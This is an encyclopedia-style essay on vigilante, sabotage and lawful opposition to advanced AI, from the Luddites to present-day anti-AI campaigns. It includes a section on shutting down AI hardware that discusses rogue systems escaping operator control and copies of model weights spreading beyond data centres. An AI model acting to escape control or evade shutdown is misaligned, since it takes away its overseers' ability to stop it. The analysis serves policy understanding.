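# Vigilante opposition to advanced AI and the emergency shutdown of AI hardware

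## Vigilantism, sabotage and shutdown: what the words mean

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised processors in racks of servers, housed in buildings with their own power and cooling equipment. Some people want to stop or slow AI by acting on this hardware. A few have attacked AI companies, officials or property on their own initiative. Lawmakers and engineers have proposed lawful ways to switch the hardware off in an emergency, above all after a loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains an AI system that acts on its own. The attackers and the lawmakers have little in common, but both face the question of who may stop AI by acting on its hardware, and by what right.

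A server without electricity stops working whether a saboteur, its owner or a government inspector cut the supply. These acts have the same physical effect, but they differ in whether the law allows them, whether they threaten people or only property, and whether the people responsible act openly. Most of the subject's vocabulary is based on these three distinctions.

### From petition to shutdown order

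Lawful protest covers speeches, petitions, donations, boycotts and authorised demonstrations. A lawful demonstration can become illegal even if the protesters do nothing new. According to *Civil Disobedience* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this happens once the police declare the assembly unlawful and order the crowd to disperse.

Civil disobedience is open, non-violent law-breaking meant to change a law or policy. The philosopher John Rawls defined it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law" (*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*). On the usual account, protesters also accept arrest to show that they respect the legal system as a whole. Philosophers disagree about how open it has to be. Rawls wanted protesters to warn the authorities in advance, but critics reply that the police would then prevent the act. Some theorists ask only that people own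 up afterwards, which would include Edward Snowden, who secretly copied US surveillance files and then identified himself as the leaker.

Sabotage is deliberately damaging or disabling property to stop an activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it under "uncivil disobedience", an umbrella term for principled law-breaking that is covert, violent, evasive or offensive. People have long disputed whether damaging property is violence. Many scholars and most authorities say it is. Others treat it as a separate category, and a few would count minor, symbolic damage as non-violent, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cone of a warhead. Asking separately about harm to people and damage to property avoids having to settle this, but damaging property can also harm people, such as those who rely on a damaged server. A roadblock on an important highway may hurt more people than a smashed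 window does, even though it breaks nothing.

Vigilantism is the use or threat of force by private people, without legal authority, to prevent or punish what they regard as a wrong. A widely used definition of terrorism is violence or the threat of violence for a political aim. By that definition, much vigilantism would also be terrorism. In *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law*, Chris MacDonald (2026) sets aside terrorism and political assassination as neighbouring practices to focus on the classic vigilante, who punishes or prevents wrongdoing on the community's behalf.

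State enforcement means that a public authority uses a power the law gives it. For AI, this would be a shutdown order, a legally binding instruction to stop or slow an AI system. The US government has already issued a similar order, which led the AI company Anthropic to cut off access to AI models in June 2026. The process took three days, according to *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (Hogg, 2026). State enforcement differs from vigilantism because it has legal authority. It can be just as forceful, since police officers can also break down doors.

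Researchers and police agencies also use the term "anti-technology extremism" to mean support for violence against technology or the people who build it, though the term's limits are disputed. The Counter Extremism Project stresses in *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* that such extremism is neither a single ideology nor an organisation, and that most opposition to data centres is lawful.

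### Who counts as a vigilante

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of vigilantism, and their disagreements matter for AI because they decide which attacks the word covers. The usual starting point is the criminologist Les Johnston (1996), in *What Is Vigilantism?*, who gave six necessary features:

- the participants plan the act in advance;
- they are private citizens who take part voluntarily;
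- they exercise a kind of "autonomous citizenship", which for Johnston makes vigilantism a social movement;
- they use force or threaten it;
- they respond to a breach of established norms, whether actual, potential or merely alleged;
- they aim to control crime or other social infractions by offering security to themselves and others.

An attack on an AI company can easily meet the conditions about planning, private status and force, but the condition about norms is harder to meet. Developing AI is legal and there is no settled social norm against it, so the attacker is enforcing a rule that he thinks ought to exist. The philosopher Travis Dumsday, whose refinement of Johnston's definition MacDonald quotes, leaves room for this by including conduct that is "noncriminal but still deviant". So does the philosopher Susanna Siegel, whose *Vigilantism and Political Vision* lists treating people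 as criminals when the law does not yet do so as one way of taking the law into one's own hands. MacDonald regards people who enforce the actual law as the core type of vigilante, though he does not object to a wider use of the word. On his narrower reading, someone who attacks an AI developer is at best a marginal vigilante.

Scholars also disagree about whether vigilantism requires force. The political scientist Regina Bateson (2021), in *The Politics of Vigilantism*, does not require it and defines vigilantism as "the extralegal prevention, investigation, or punishment of offenses". MacDonald has some sympathy with this, since economic harm can hurt its target as much as a beating. But he objects that her definition would probably include a person who records a neighbour's parking violations, or a crowd outside the offices of a company that it thinks has behaved badly. For AI that objection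 seems decisive, because a definition that doesn't distinguish a picket line from a firebomb is of little use to people who must respond to them differently. If vigilantism requires force, violently destroying equipment to prevent a perceived wrong is both sabotage and vigilantism, while quietly disabling a machine is only sabotage. Dumsday is stricter and requires violence against the alleged wrongdoers themselves, so wrecking an unoccupied server room might not count as vigilantism.

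Scholars also disagree about whether vigilantism must be outside the law. Moncada (2017), in *Varieties of vigilantism*, like Bateson, makes "extra-legal" part of the definition. Johnston deliberately did not, partly because legality can be hard to determine, as when a jury acquits a vigilante despite the evidence. Tuesta (2025), in *Is vigilantism an "extralegal" phenomenon?*, adds that using the term means treating the state's classifications as neutral and universal, and overlooks places where several legal orders coexist. Siegel makes the more basic objection that "outside the law" is ambiguous, and that both readings include acts that are not vigilantism. If it means illegal, it includes trampling a neighbour's flowerbed because he insulted your dog, and if it means neither forbidden nor required by law, it includes fitting an extra lock to your own door.

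Siegel borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between rules about conduct, such as where a driver may park, and rules about who may enforce them, such as who may issue the fine. A vigilante typically ignores the rules about enforcement. "Without legal authority" is therefore a better phrase than "illegal" or "extralegal", and it also distinguishes a private attack on a data centre from a valid order to close one.

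Scholars disagree about whether a lone attacker can be a vigilante. David Kopel argues in *Vigilantism* (2022) that vigilantism is by definition a group activity, and that people misuse the word when they apply it to one person on a private crusade. Moncada also speaks of collective violence. American history supports Kopel. A typical nineteenth-century vigilance committee had several hundred members and a hierarchy, and some held trials that ended in acquittals. The San Francisco committee of 1851 arrested 91 people, executed four, and handed over or released 58. MacDonald, by contrast, counts individuals as well as groups, and thinks the emphasis on social movements poorly fits modern societies, where vigilante bands are rare.

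MacDonald's usage suits this subject better. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged one man over an alleged firebomb attack on an AI executive's home, and the question of what right a person has to use force is the same however many people join in. Kopel's restriction to groups still reflects a difference, since a committee's members could at least check one another and a lone attacker has no one to check him. Motive also limits the term. According to MacDonald, most social scientists treat vigilantism as impersonal, meaning that it defends a community's norms rather than the vigilante's own interests. By that definition, a dismissed worker who smashes his former employer's equipment out of spite is a vandal rather than a vigilante.

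### Five cases

The following cases are invented.

| Case | Legal? | Open? | What it threatens | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters sit in front of an AI company's office door until the police carry them away | No | Yes | Neither people nor property | Civil disobedience |
| A technician cuts the power to a server that her manager told her to leave running | Probably not | Only if she owns up | Property | Sabotage |
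| An unsigned letter threatens a councillor with injury if she votes for a data centre | No | No | A person | Vigilantism or terrorism |
| A company takes its own model out of service after it behaves strangely | Yes | Usually | Neither | An owner's control of its own system |
| A minister orders a data centre to close | Only if a law gives the minister that power | Usually | The owner's use of property | State enforcement |

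The blockade is the easiest to classify, but some theorists would still object to calling it civil disobedience, because they hold that civil disobedience may only persuade, and people who block a door also coerce. Martin Luther King Jr. thought that appeals to conscience were insufficient without some "constructive coercive power". Siegel distinguishes protesters, who typically appeal to others to make a change, from vigilantes, who make it themselves, at once. Protesters who sit in a doorway for a morning to attract attention are making an appeal. That description fits less well if they intend to stay until the company can no longer operate.

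The technician is hard to classify. She has lawful access to the machine and breaks nothing, yet she disables property to stop an activity. If she reports herself straight away and accepts the consequences, she comes close to civil disobedience. Siegel puts some whistleblowers on the border between protest and vigilantism because they break a duty of secrecy but rely on others to complete the change, whereas the technician completes it herself. If her employer had given staff standing permission to stop a machine in an emergency, the same action would be part of her job.

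The letter writer is trying to frighten a councillor into a decision, which is nearer to terrorism. On a strict reading of Johnston, he is not enforcing any established norm, because the councillor has broken no law by voting. If the writer believes he is preventing a grave wrong, he also fits the broader definition of a vigilante.

A company needs no permission to stop its own model, although its customers may have a claim under their contracts. A shutdown is harder to classify when a government is behind the decision. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June 2026, for example, was both an operator's act and state enforcement.

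The ministerial order is lawful only if a law supports it, and often there may be no such law. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. A minister who went ahead without authority would not be a vigilante on the definition above, because a minister is not acting as a private person. Siegel takes a wider view, arguing that officials, too, can take the law into their own hands when they disregard the limits on their powers.

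### The machines and the model

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the calculations that train and run AI models. Compute is the processing power available for AI. A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, and an AI server usually holds several AI chips. A data centre is a building that houses servers with their power, cooling and network connections. Data centres normally draw electricity from the public grid, with backup supplies on site in case the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

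Network connections join many chips together inside a data centre, so that a model too large for one chip can run across several. They also carry requests from outside. When someone opens a website, their device first looks up the server's address in a directory called the Domain Name System and then contacts that server (Rockefeller Institute, 2026). A question to a chatbot reaches a data centre in much the same way. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that turning off a phone therefore does nothing to the model its user reaches through it.

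A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text or other data, split into small units called tokens, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to compute an answer without changing them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and inference about two. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the training run takes as much computation as 30 billion such answers.

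The purpose of a shutdown depends on this difference. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish restrictions on training, on inference and on post-training, which is further adjustment of a model after its main training. Stopping a training run prevents the creation of a new model. If a dangerous model already exists, they argue, governments have to restrict inference, and measures aimed only at training matter less.

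Weights are also easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example fills 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, whether the developer published the weights, someone stole them or a backup was kept in another country. Closing one data centre stops only the copies running there. Barnett and colleagues consider it technically fairly straightforward to shut down a system while it stays inside data centres, but they doubt that anyone could stop it once copies have spread widely across personal computers.

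Journalists and lawmakers use the term kill switch for any means of stopping an AI system in an emergency, in software or hardware. It suggests a single button, and Axios (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, reported that there is none, since strong AI systems run across many computers at once. What the US politicians Lieu and Moran want, according to the broadcaster DW, is a power for the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model, which the company would do by disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. People can intervene at several points:

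- at the account, where a provider cuts off one user or one program;
- at the model, which its operator can withdraw from service for everyone;
- at the server, by switching off the machines that run it;
- at the building, by disconnecting a whole data centre from its power or its network;
- at the chip, through an off-switch, a built-in mechanism that stops the chip working unless it keeps receiving authorisation.

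## Groups that destroyed machines before modern AI

In 1675 silk weavers in Spitalfields, a poor part of London, spent four days breaking and burning new looms. One man with such a loom could do nearly as much work as twenty men without one. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes this as the first major act of machine-breaking on record. English workers went on attacking machinery until the 1830s, and historians have studied these attacks closely enough to give some indication of whether the machines came back. Attacks since 1980 on computers, crops, researchers and phone masts have mostly involved far fewer people, and their effects are harder to trace.

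### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machinery in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816. They claimed to follow a fictional "General Ludd", named after a Ned Lud who had destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' writings, describes them as mainly skilled artisans who did not oppose all technology, although people now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes new technology. Their grievances differed from region to region.

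Knitters in the Midlands attacked stocking frames, knitting machines that the trade had used for about two centuries. Many knitters rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who employed them. The knitters objected to low piece rates, payment in goods instead of cash, the hiring of men who had not served an apprenticeship, and wide frames that produced cheap, poor-quality stockings. In February 1811 knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, disabled some frames without breaking them and offered to repair them if the hosiers met their terms. The hosiers did not, and on 11 March a crowd destroyed about 60 frames there. When knitters attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell that November, they broke all his wide frames but left the standard ones alone, even though one attacker had died of a gunshot in the fighting.

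The Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, wanted to get rid of the shearing frame because it did their job. Lancashire weavers attacked power looms, and machine-breaking there happened alongside food riots and demands for political reform.

The Luddites mostly attacked property for the first year. That changed in Yorkshire in April 1812, after the defenders of William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds killed two attackers. Croppers then tried to kill Cartwright, murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, and turned from breaking machines to raiding houses for weapons.

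Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, notes that the government sent 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, more than Wellington had when he began his campaign in Portugal and Spain in 1808. The Frame Breaking Act of 1812 raised the maximum penalty for breaking a frame from fourteen years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. Griffin thinks neither the troops nor the Act had much immediate effect in the Midlands, where attacks continued into March. The largest trials were at York in January 1813. The published record, *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery*, covers 64 accused, and The National Archives' *Record revealed* puts the number hanged at 17. Three were hanged for Horsfall's murder, five for the attack on Rawfolds and nine for robberies or burglaries.

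The damage was comparatively small. Horn estimates that the first wave of Luddite attacks in the Midlands destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames, worth £6,000 to £10,000, and that the early outbreaks in all three regions together cost perhaps £100,000. He counts more than thirty Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813.

The Luddites fit Johnston's definition of vigilantism better than people who attack AI companies do, because they were defending an established norm that had recently been law. An old statute had barred the woollen trades from hiring workers who had not served an apprenticeship, and Parliament repealed it only in 1809. Weavers had also petitioned for protection, and one petition supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures, but Parliament had done almost nothing.

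### Bargaining by riot

The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) argued in *The machine breakers* that the knitters, who had no quarrel with the stocking frame, broke it to put pressure on their employers. He called this "collective bargaining by riot" and regarded it as an ordinary technique of labour disputes before trade unions were strong. Miners in north-east England had no objection to pithead machinery, but they burned it in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. In 1765 they smashed machines again and won the right to choose their employer when their annual contracts ended.

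Hobsbawm thought machine-breaking suited the knitters' conditions. They worked in scattered villages, often had no strike fund and could not easily stop others from taking their places. Breaking a machine ensured that nobody would work it, at least for a while. The town clerk of Nottingham wrote in 1814 that destroying frames was perhaps the knitters' most effective way to coerce hosiers who owned them.

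Hobsbawm distinguished this from attacks on machines that threatened jobs, such as the croppers' campaign. He thought such attacks were rarer and more selective than legend suggests. In Lancashire around 1779, rioters spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones that suited only factories. He also found sympathy for the wreckers well beyond the working class. Nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

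Later historians have disputed parts of this account. Hobsbawm wrote that organised unions hardly existed yet in these trades, but Griffin points to Wiltshire in 1802, where cloth workers who attacked mills had also formed an early union. By contrast, Matthew Roberts, whose work Griffin discusses, finds that union activity and appeals to the law mattered in Nottingham itself but were not central in the surrounding villages, where much of the frame-breaking took place. Griffin concludes that a single concept cannot cover every district. Another objection is political. According to the historian Adrian Randall, *Captain Swing*, Hobsbawm's later book with George Rudé about the farm riots of 1830, left readers in no doubt that the rioters resembled the rural rebels of the post-war world.

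Economic historians have tended to be less interested in machine-breaking. According to *Reinterpreting 'Luddism'* (2010), most textbooks barely mention it, and when they do, they treat workers' resistance as a futile, minor obstacle. Horn cites Joel Mokyr as the most notable recent author to portray the attacks as last-ditch efforts with little chance of success.

Hobsbawm's reading fits the Midlands knitters well but the croppers poorly, because the croppers could not have settled for better wages on a machine that made them unnecessary. For the knitters, a higher piece rate counted as success, even if every frame in Nottingham was back in use. By that measure they had some success. After the first attacks, a public meeting on 26 March 1811 condemned the frame-breaking but also resolved to restore the old rates. However, many hosiers did not keep to later agreements.

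### The Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from the husk. Farm labourers traditionally did it by hand in winter, when there was little other work, and it provided up to half of their winter income. The threshing machine, invented in 1786, multiplied output per worker by about five when driven by horses and ten when driven by water. It also let farmers replace men with women and children, who were paid less.

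The first attack of the Swing riots took place near Elham, in Kent, on 24 August 1830. Griffin shows that it followed a long local dispute. A group of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers had warned their neighbours to stop using threshing machines, and attacked only those who ignored the warning. The magistrates feared reprisals and sentenced the first men convicted to four days in jail, though they could have transported them for seven years. Workers elsewhere took the sentence as a vindication, and the protests spread. The movement had no overall leader or plan, and took its name from the threatening letters signed "Swing".

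Besides breaking machines, rioters demanded higher wages, more generous poor relief and lower tithes, the compulsory payments to the church. In parts of Hampshire with few threshing machines, they destroyed two workhouses instead. Many of the machines they broke had run for years without trouble, but Griffin thinks that by 1830 these machines had become symbols of the labourers' poverty.

The rioters also had unexpected help from some farmers and magistrates. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that some farmers left their machines in the open for crowds to destroy. Other farmers hoped that the labourers' anger would bring down their tithes. Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, rebuked magistrates who were advising farmers to give up their machines.

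The government sent troops against the Swing rioters and set up special courts in five counties. The courts heard 992 cases and sentenced 227 people to death, though most escaped execution. Across the country the authorities hanged 19 people, imprisoned 644 and transported 505, the largest group Britain ever transported for a single episode of unrest. Horn counts only two people killed by the Luddites and the Swing rioters together.

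### Measuring the effect of threshing machines

Bad harvests, cuts in poor relief and news of revolution in France contributed to the unrest, so historians had long disagreed about how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to measure the machines' effect across 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 for the phrase "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers, and added machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture. They took their data on the riots from a database of more than 3,000 incidents between 1830 and 1832, compiled from court records and newspapers.

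Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a known machine and in 13.6 percent of the others. Each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more incidents in a regression that controlled for population density, the share of farm workers and several other differences between parishes. The average parish had 0.31 incidents.

That alone does not show that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already restless, which would hide part of the effect, or something else may have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrumental variable, meaning something that influences the number of machines but should influence riots only through the machines. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil, so farmers in parishes with heavy clay bought fewer machines.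 A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.4 riots for each extra machine.

This estimate is about sixteen times the simple one. Caprettini and Voth attribute part of the gap to missing data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement, and errors of this kind make a simple regression understate the effect. The larger estimate also holds only if soil affected unrest solely through the machines. Wheat farms may have needed more labourers at harvest and left more of them idle in winter, whether or not they had a machine. Heavy soil was unrelated to earlier riots, poor relief or population density, which makes a separate effect of soil less likely but does not rule it out. The evidence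 that machines led to riots is good, but the estimate of six riots per machine is much less certain.

The link between machines and riots also varied with local conditions. It was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where a labourer could look for other work, as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth regard both comparisons as suggestive, because they could not apply the soil method to the smaller samples.

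Hobsbawm called the labourers' machine-breaking during the riots perhaps the most effective of all, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Griffin agrees that in many districts they were not in general use again until the start of the 1840s, and calls this arguably the movement's greatest success. Farmers who repaired or replaced a machine risked arson for years afterwards.

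Voth and Caprettini measured the delay in *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 discussion paper revised in 2019. They counted advertisements for threshing and mowing machines in eight sample years between 1832 and 1853, and compared parishes by their distance from the nearest attack. A parish at an average distance adopted 42 percent more machines than one where rioters had struck, and in the decade after the riots it had a third more inventors with patents. The 2020 article omits this analysis, which does not use the soil method, so districts that rioted may have differed in other ways. The analysis also relies on advertisements, and a farmer who feared arson had good reason not to advertise his machine. Still, the figures agree with Hobsbawm's and Griffin's accounts, and a delay of about ten years in the worst-affected districts seems likely.

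### From computers to phone masts

Between 1980 and 1983 a French group called CLODO attacked the offices of computer companies and a government computer centre around Toulouse. Its initials stood for *Comité liquidant ou détournant les ordinateurs*, roughly "committee for liquidating or diverting computers". Its members said they worked with computers themselves, and objected to states and employers using computers to keep files on people and control them. They injured nobody, and the police never identified them. The attacks had no visible effect on French computing, and in the same years the state began to put terminals for Minitel, an early online service, into people's homes.

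Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who became known as the Unabomber, acted alone and attacked people rather than machines. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23, including academics and the owner of a computer shop. He believed that industrial technology formed a single system that took away people's freedom, and that reform could not fix it. In 1995 the *Washington Post* published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he offered to stop killing if it was published. His brother recognised the ideas and went to the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He died in prison in 2023.

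Kaczynski's bombings did not slow any technology, but his manifesto found readers he had not expected and sometimes did not want. The security news site HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* traces its use by anarchists, radical environmentalists and the far right. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, copied passages from it into his own manifesto. Kaczynski rejected white supremacism, but some neo-Nazis still call him a saint. In spring 2026, police in Rome detained a man over alleged plans for attacks influenced by Kaczynski. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that the suspect allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers.

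The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) was a network of environmentalists with no central leadership, and it overlapped with the Animal Liberation Front. HSToday attributes at least 189 acts of vandalism and arson, but no deaths, to the two movements over more than three decades. An attack on a Colorado ski resort in 1998 caused $12 million of damage. The ELF also attacked research on genetically modified (GM) plants. In 2001 its members burned a building at the University of Washington to stop a scientist who they wrongly believed was genetically engineering poplar trees. The FBI broke up much of the network after 2004. A federal court later sentenced one activist, Marie Mason, to almost 22 years in prison, mainly for an arson attack on a GM research office in Michigan.

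Other opponents of GM crops acted openly. In 1999 Lord Melchett, Greenpeace's UK director, led activists in cutting down part of a trial field of GM maize in Norfolk. They waited to be arrested, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. In France, thousands of people signed up as *faucheurs volontaires*, or volunteer reapers, from 2003. Because these groups acted openly and harmed nobody, they came closer to civil disobedience than the ELF did.

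They also came closer than other modern campaigners to getting what they wanted. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2008 France banned the only GM maize its farmers grew. It is hard to say how much the destruction contributed, since most European consumers disliked GM food, supermarkets had removed it and several governments opposed it. The British case suggests that the destruction may even have been counterproductive. The Norfolk field was part of a government programme that tested whether GM crops harmed wildlife. Enough trials survived for scientists to find that two of the crops did, and in 2004 ministers refused to let farmers grow them.

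The next attacks targeted individuals. In 2011 a Mexican group called Individualists Tending Toward the Wild bombed people connected with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. One bomb injured two academics near Mexico City. The group imitated Kaczynski, who disowned it in 2012. It later declared war on all of humanity and admitted that it had no hope of winning. In May 2012 two Italian anarchists shot and wounded Roberto Adinolfi, the head of the nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, in Genoa. Both went to prison. Italian voters had rejected a return to nuclear power by about 94 percent in a referendum eleven months earlier, so little would have changed in Italy even if the company had given in completely.

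In spring 2020, people in Britain, the Netherlands and several other countries set fire to phone masts because they believed that 5G, the new mobile network standard, caused or spread COVID-19. The belief was false, and many of the masts did not carry 5G. The arsonists mostly had no organisation beyond social media. British courts jailed some of them. Other people threatened or assaulted telecoms engineers. The networks repaired the masts and kept building. The British government delayed 5G far more when it ordered companies in July 2020 to remove equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei from their 5G networks. Ministers expected that order and earlier restrictions to set 5G back by two to three years.

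Fiction and forecasting also describe conflicts driven by fear of machine intelligence itself. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has abolished most machinery. Centuries earlier, a professor had argued that machines were evolving faster than humans, would become conscious and would eventually rule. After a civil war that killed half the population, the winners destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. *The Artilect War* (2005), by Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, forecasts a similar conflict. De Garis expected humanity to split later this century between "Cosmists", who would want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would fight to prevent it, and he thought the war could kill billions. Neither book is evidence about what people will do. Both describe wars between large parts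 of society, whereas nearly all the real attackers since 1980 have been small groups or individuals.

### When sabotage delayed a technology

| Case | Who acted | People harmed | State response | Effect on the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Textile workers with wide local support | At least one killed | Troops, a new capital crime, over 30 hangings | Some small workshops stopped using frames; large mills continued |
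| Swing rioters | Labourers, craftsmen and some farmers | At most one killed | 19 hangings, 505 people transported | Delay of about ten years in many districts |
| CLODO | A small secret group | None | No arrests | None visible |
| Kaczynski | One man | Three killed, 23 injured | Life in prison | None visible |
| Earth Liberation Front | Small secret cells | None killed | Long prison sentences | Damage to single projects |
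| GM crop destroyers | Open campaigners with wide public support | None | Mostly light penalties, some acquittals | Tight limits in Europe, with several causes |
| Mexican and Italian attackers | Very small groups | Several injured | Prison for the two Italians | None visible |
| 5G arsonists | Scattered individuals | Engineers assaulted | Prison for some | None lasting |

In the clearest cases of delay, many owners were half-hearted about their machines. Threshing machines saved a farmer little when labour was cheap, and if he gave his up, men with hand tools could do the work. Owners were also half-hearted in some earlier cases that Griffin and Hobsbawm describe. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of general use until the late 1780s, and attacks in 1802 delayed new cloth-finishing machines in Wiltshire for several years. Owners who had staked their business on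 machinery defended it. Around Leeds in 1812, most shearing frames outside the largest mills were out of use within a fortnight because croppers had broken them or owners had disabled them, but the largest mills hired guards and kept operating. Companies that have spent billions on AI data centres are more like those mill owners than like Kent farmers with threshing machines.

Delaying machinery in one place could also mean growth in another. Hobsbawm repeats a report that fear of the Norwich weavers kept machines out of that city. The woollen districts of East Anglia later lost nearly all their trade to Yorkshire, which used more machinery.

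The state's attitude mattered as much as the owners'. Horn argues that machine-breaking had a greater effect in France than in England, although English workers were more militant. French workers wrecked machines in 1789, at the start of the Revolution, and for years afterwards fear of another rising discouraged French manufacturers from mechanising. The British government faced no comparable threat and could send soldiers to protect its innovators. On this view, sabotage changed investment when owners doubted that the state would or could protect them.

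Attackers who killed people were punished severely, but those who killed nobody could also receive harsh sentences. Most of the men transported after the Swing riots had only damaged property, demanded money or joined a crowd, and the ELF's long sentences were for arson. It is less clear whether repression stopped the attacks. The mild sentence at Elham encouraged more riots, but the harsh ones later that winter provoked revenge attacks in some districts. Attacks on threshing machines became rare partly because so few machines were left.

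All of these lessons come from famous cases, which are a skewed sample because cases tend to become famous when a trial, a death or a published manifesto leaves a record. Quiet successes are probably missing, since a farmer who decides against a machine because a neighbour has muttered about fire usually leaves no record. So are the many small attacks that changed nothing. Griffin notes that historians have barely studied machine-breaking in Wales, Scotland or the West Midlands. Lubrano points out that there is still no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks in recent decades, and that researchers have often misclassified them, even listing Kaczynski as an environmentalist. The famous cases can show how an attack caused a delay, but without a fuller count nobody can say what share of attacks did so.

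## Opposition to AI today, from lawful protest to attacks

Most opposition to AI is lawful, and nobody has identified an organisation that exists to attack AI companies or data centres. In September 2025 the risk consultancy RANE reported only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure in *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*. In 2026 the violence escalated to attacks on people's homes. The suspects in these cases did not share a single cause and, as far as anyone knows, acted alone or in small groups.

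### Campaigns for a pause

PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose models until developers can make them safe. Its volunteers hold demonstrations and write to politicians, and the group tells them to stay within the law. In August 2025 it published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety reporting. ControlAI, a non-profit based in London, relies more on lobbying. Its staff brief lawmakers individually, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Both groups want governments, not private individuals, to decide when AI development should stop.

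Activists formed Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. The group wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. From autumn 2024 its members engaged in civil disobedience, repeatedly blocking the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and letting the police arrest them. Some who faced trial said they wanted a jury to hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

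One of the group's founders then abandoned non-violence, according to his former colleagues. On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors because it had learned a man previously associated with Stop AI might want to hurt them. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. That member feared he might get a weapon and use it against people working on superintelligence. The group expelled him and told the police. No attack took place that day.

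The alert is some evidence that a non-violent campaign can include a person who is ready to go further, and that it can also restrain him. Stop AI's members knew the man well enough to notice the change, and they warned the police.

### Local campaigns against data centres

Far more people campaign against data centres, often with little interest in whether an AI system might one day escape human control. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition in the United States, counted 396 local groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026, though some of that increase may come from more thorough searching. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects. Data Center Watch had earlier valued the projects blocked or delayed between March and June 2025 at about $98 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as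 Anger Spreads* (2026). These figures combine blocked and delayed projects, so they do not show how much computing capacity the campaigns have prevented.

Most of the public agrees with the campaigners. Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, and opponents mentioned water and energy use, pollution and rising utility bills. Attitudes to AI in general have worsened. Half of US adults told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 68 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly.

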